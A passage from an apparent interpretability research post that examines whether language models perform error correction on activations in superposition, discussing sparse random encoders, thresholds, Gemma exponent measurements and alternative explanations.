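Although the encoder E is random, its design favours the feature directions, because each feature has its own coordinate and connects to only a few units. In the network with 8,192 features, a tenth of E's entries are nonzero, so a push of length 1 along a feature changes the weighted sums Ex by 1 at about 100 units. A push of the same length in a random direction changes them by about 0.3 at all 1,024 units. The push along a feature has a much larger effect because tanh³ suppresses small inputs. If the entries of E came from a normal distribution instead, every direction would be spread over all the units, and the feature directions would have no advantage.

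In Vaintrob's original experiment, the encoder and decoder were both trainable, and training produced this structure. When there were more features than hidden units, the encoder weights clustered near 0 and about ±1.5. The signs looked random, but the sparse pattern was learned. Vaintrob chose tanh³ to simplify the theory and expects some of the main behaviour to carry over to ReLU.

### What training would have to supply

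A threshold can favour the directions set by its units' input weights, but the activation function's formula does not determine those directions. In a language model, GELU or Swish could supply the threshold, and training could align the weights with useful features.

The constructions of Hänni and colleagues also differ in how much they depend on the feature directions. They prove that a suitable linear readout can recover which pairs of features are active together from a wide enough ReLU layer with random weights. Their error-correction layer also has a random pattern of connections, but it first applies a matrix made of the incoming feature directions, which it needs to separate signal from interference.

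An untrained Gemma should therefore show an exponent near 2 for the same contrastive directions, because its random weights have no special relation to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only trained language models, so this prediction is still untested.

It is also uncertain how readily training produces computation in superposition. An earlier trained toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the model mixed its inputs through a noisy residual stream, and concluded that it was probably not computing in superposition. An exponent above 2 in Gemma fits the theory, but unequal sensitivity to different directions could also have other causes.

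### Other explanations

The measurements do not rule out the two alternatives to error correction that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise, which are general learned robustness and a return of displaced activations to the curved surface where real ones lie. They argue that general robustness would not invalidate their main result, because the candidates would still have higher exponents than the controls. That is right, but the result would then show only that the network favours certain directions, and would no longer be evidence of error correction.

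If later layers return activations to such a surface, the network responds to whether an activation resembles a real one, and features don't have to be fixed directions with the same meaning everywhere.

Mixtures of features could help separate this explanation from thresholds on single features. When the experimenters rotated an activation towards both poverty and femininity, Gemma continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a homeless woman. This mixture is an ordinary thing to write about, so a point in its direction may lie close to the surface. A mixture of two features that rarely occur together, such as Haskell code and Japanese prose, should lie further away. If distance from the surface matters, rotating towards the first mixture should leave the flat region sooner than rotating towards the second, after correcting for how sensitive the model is to each pure direction.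 If each feature has its own threshold, how often the two occur together should make little difference.

A high exponent is not enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Thresholds may explain this, because a few units with large weights could raise a direction's exponent whether or not it represents a concept. The toy denoiser would be a good place to test this, because its true features are known and can be compared with the directions the search finds.
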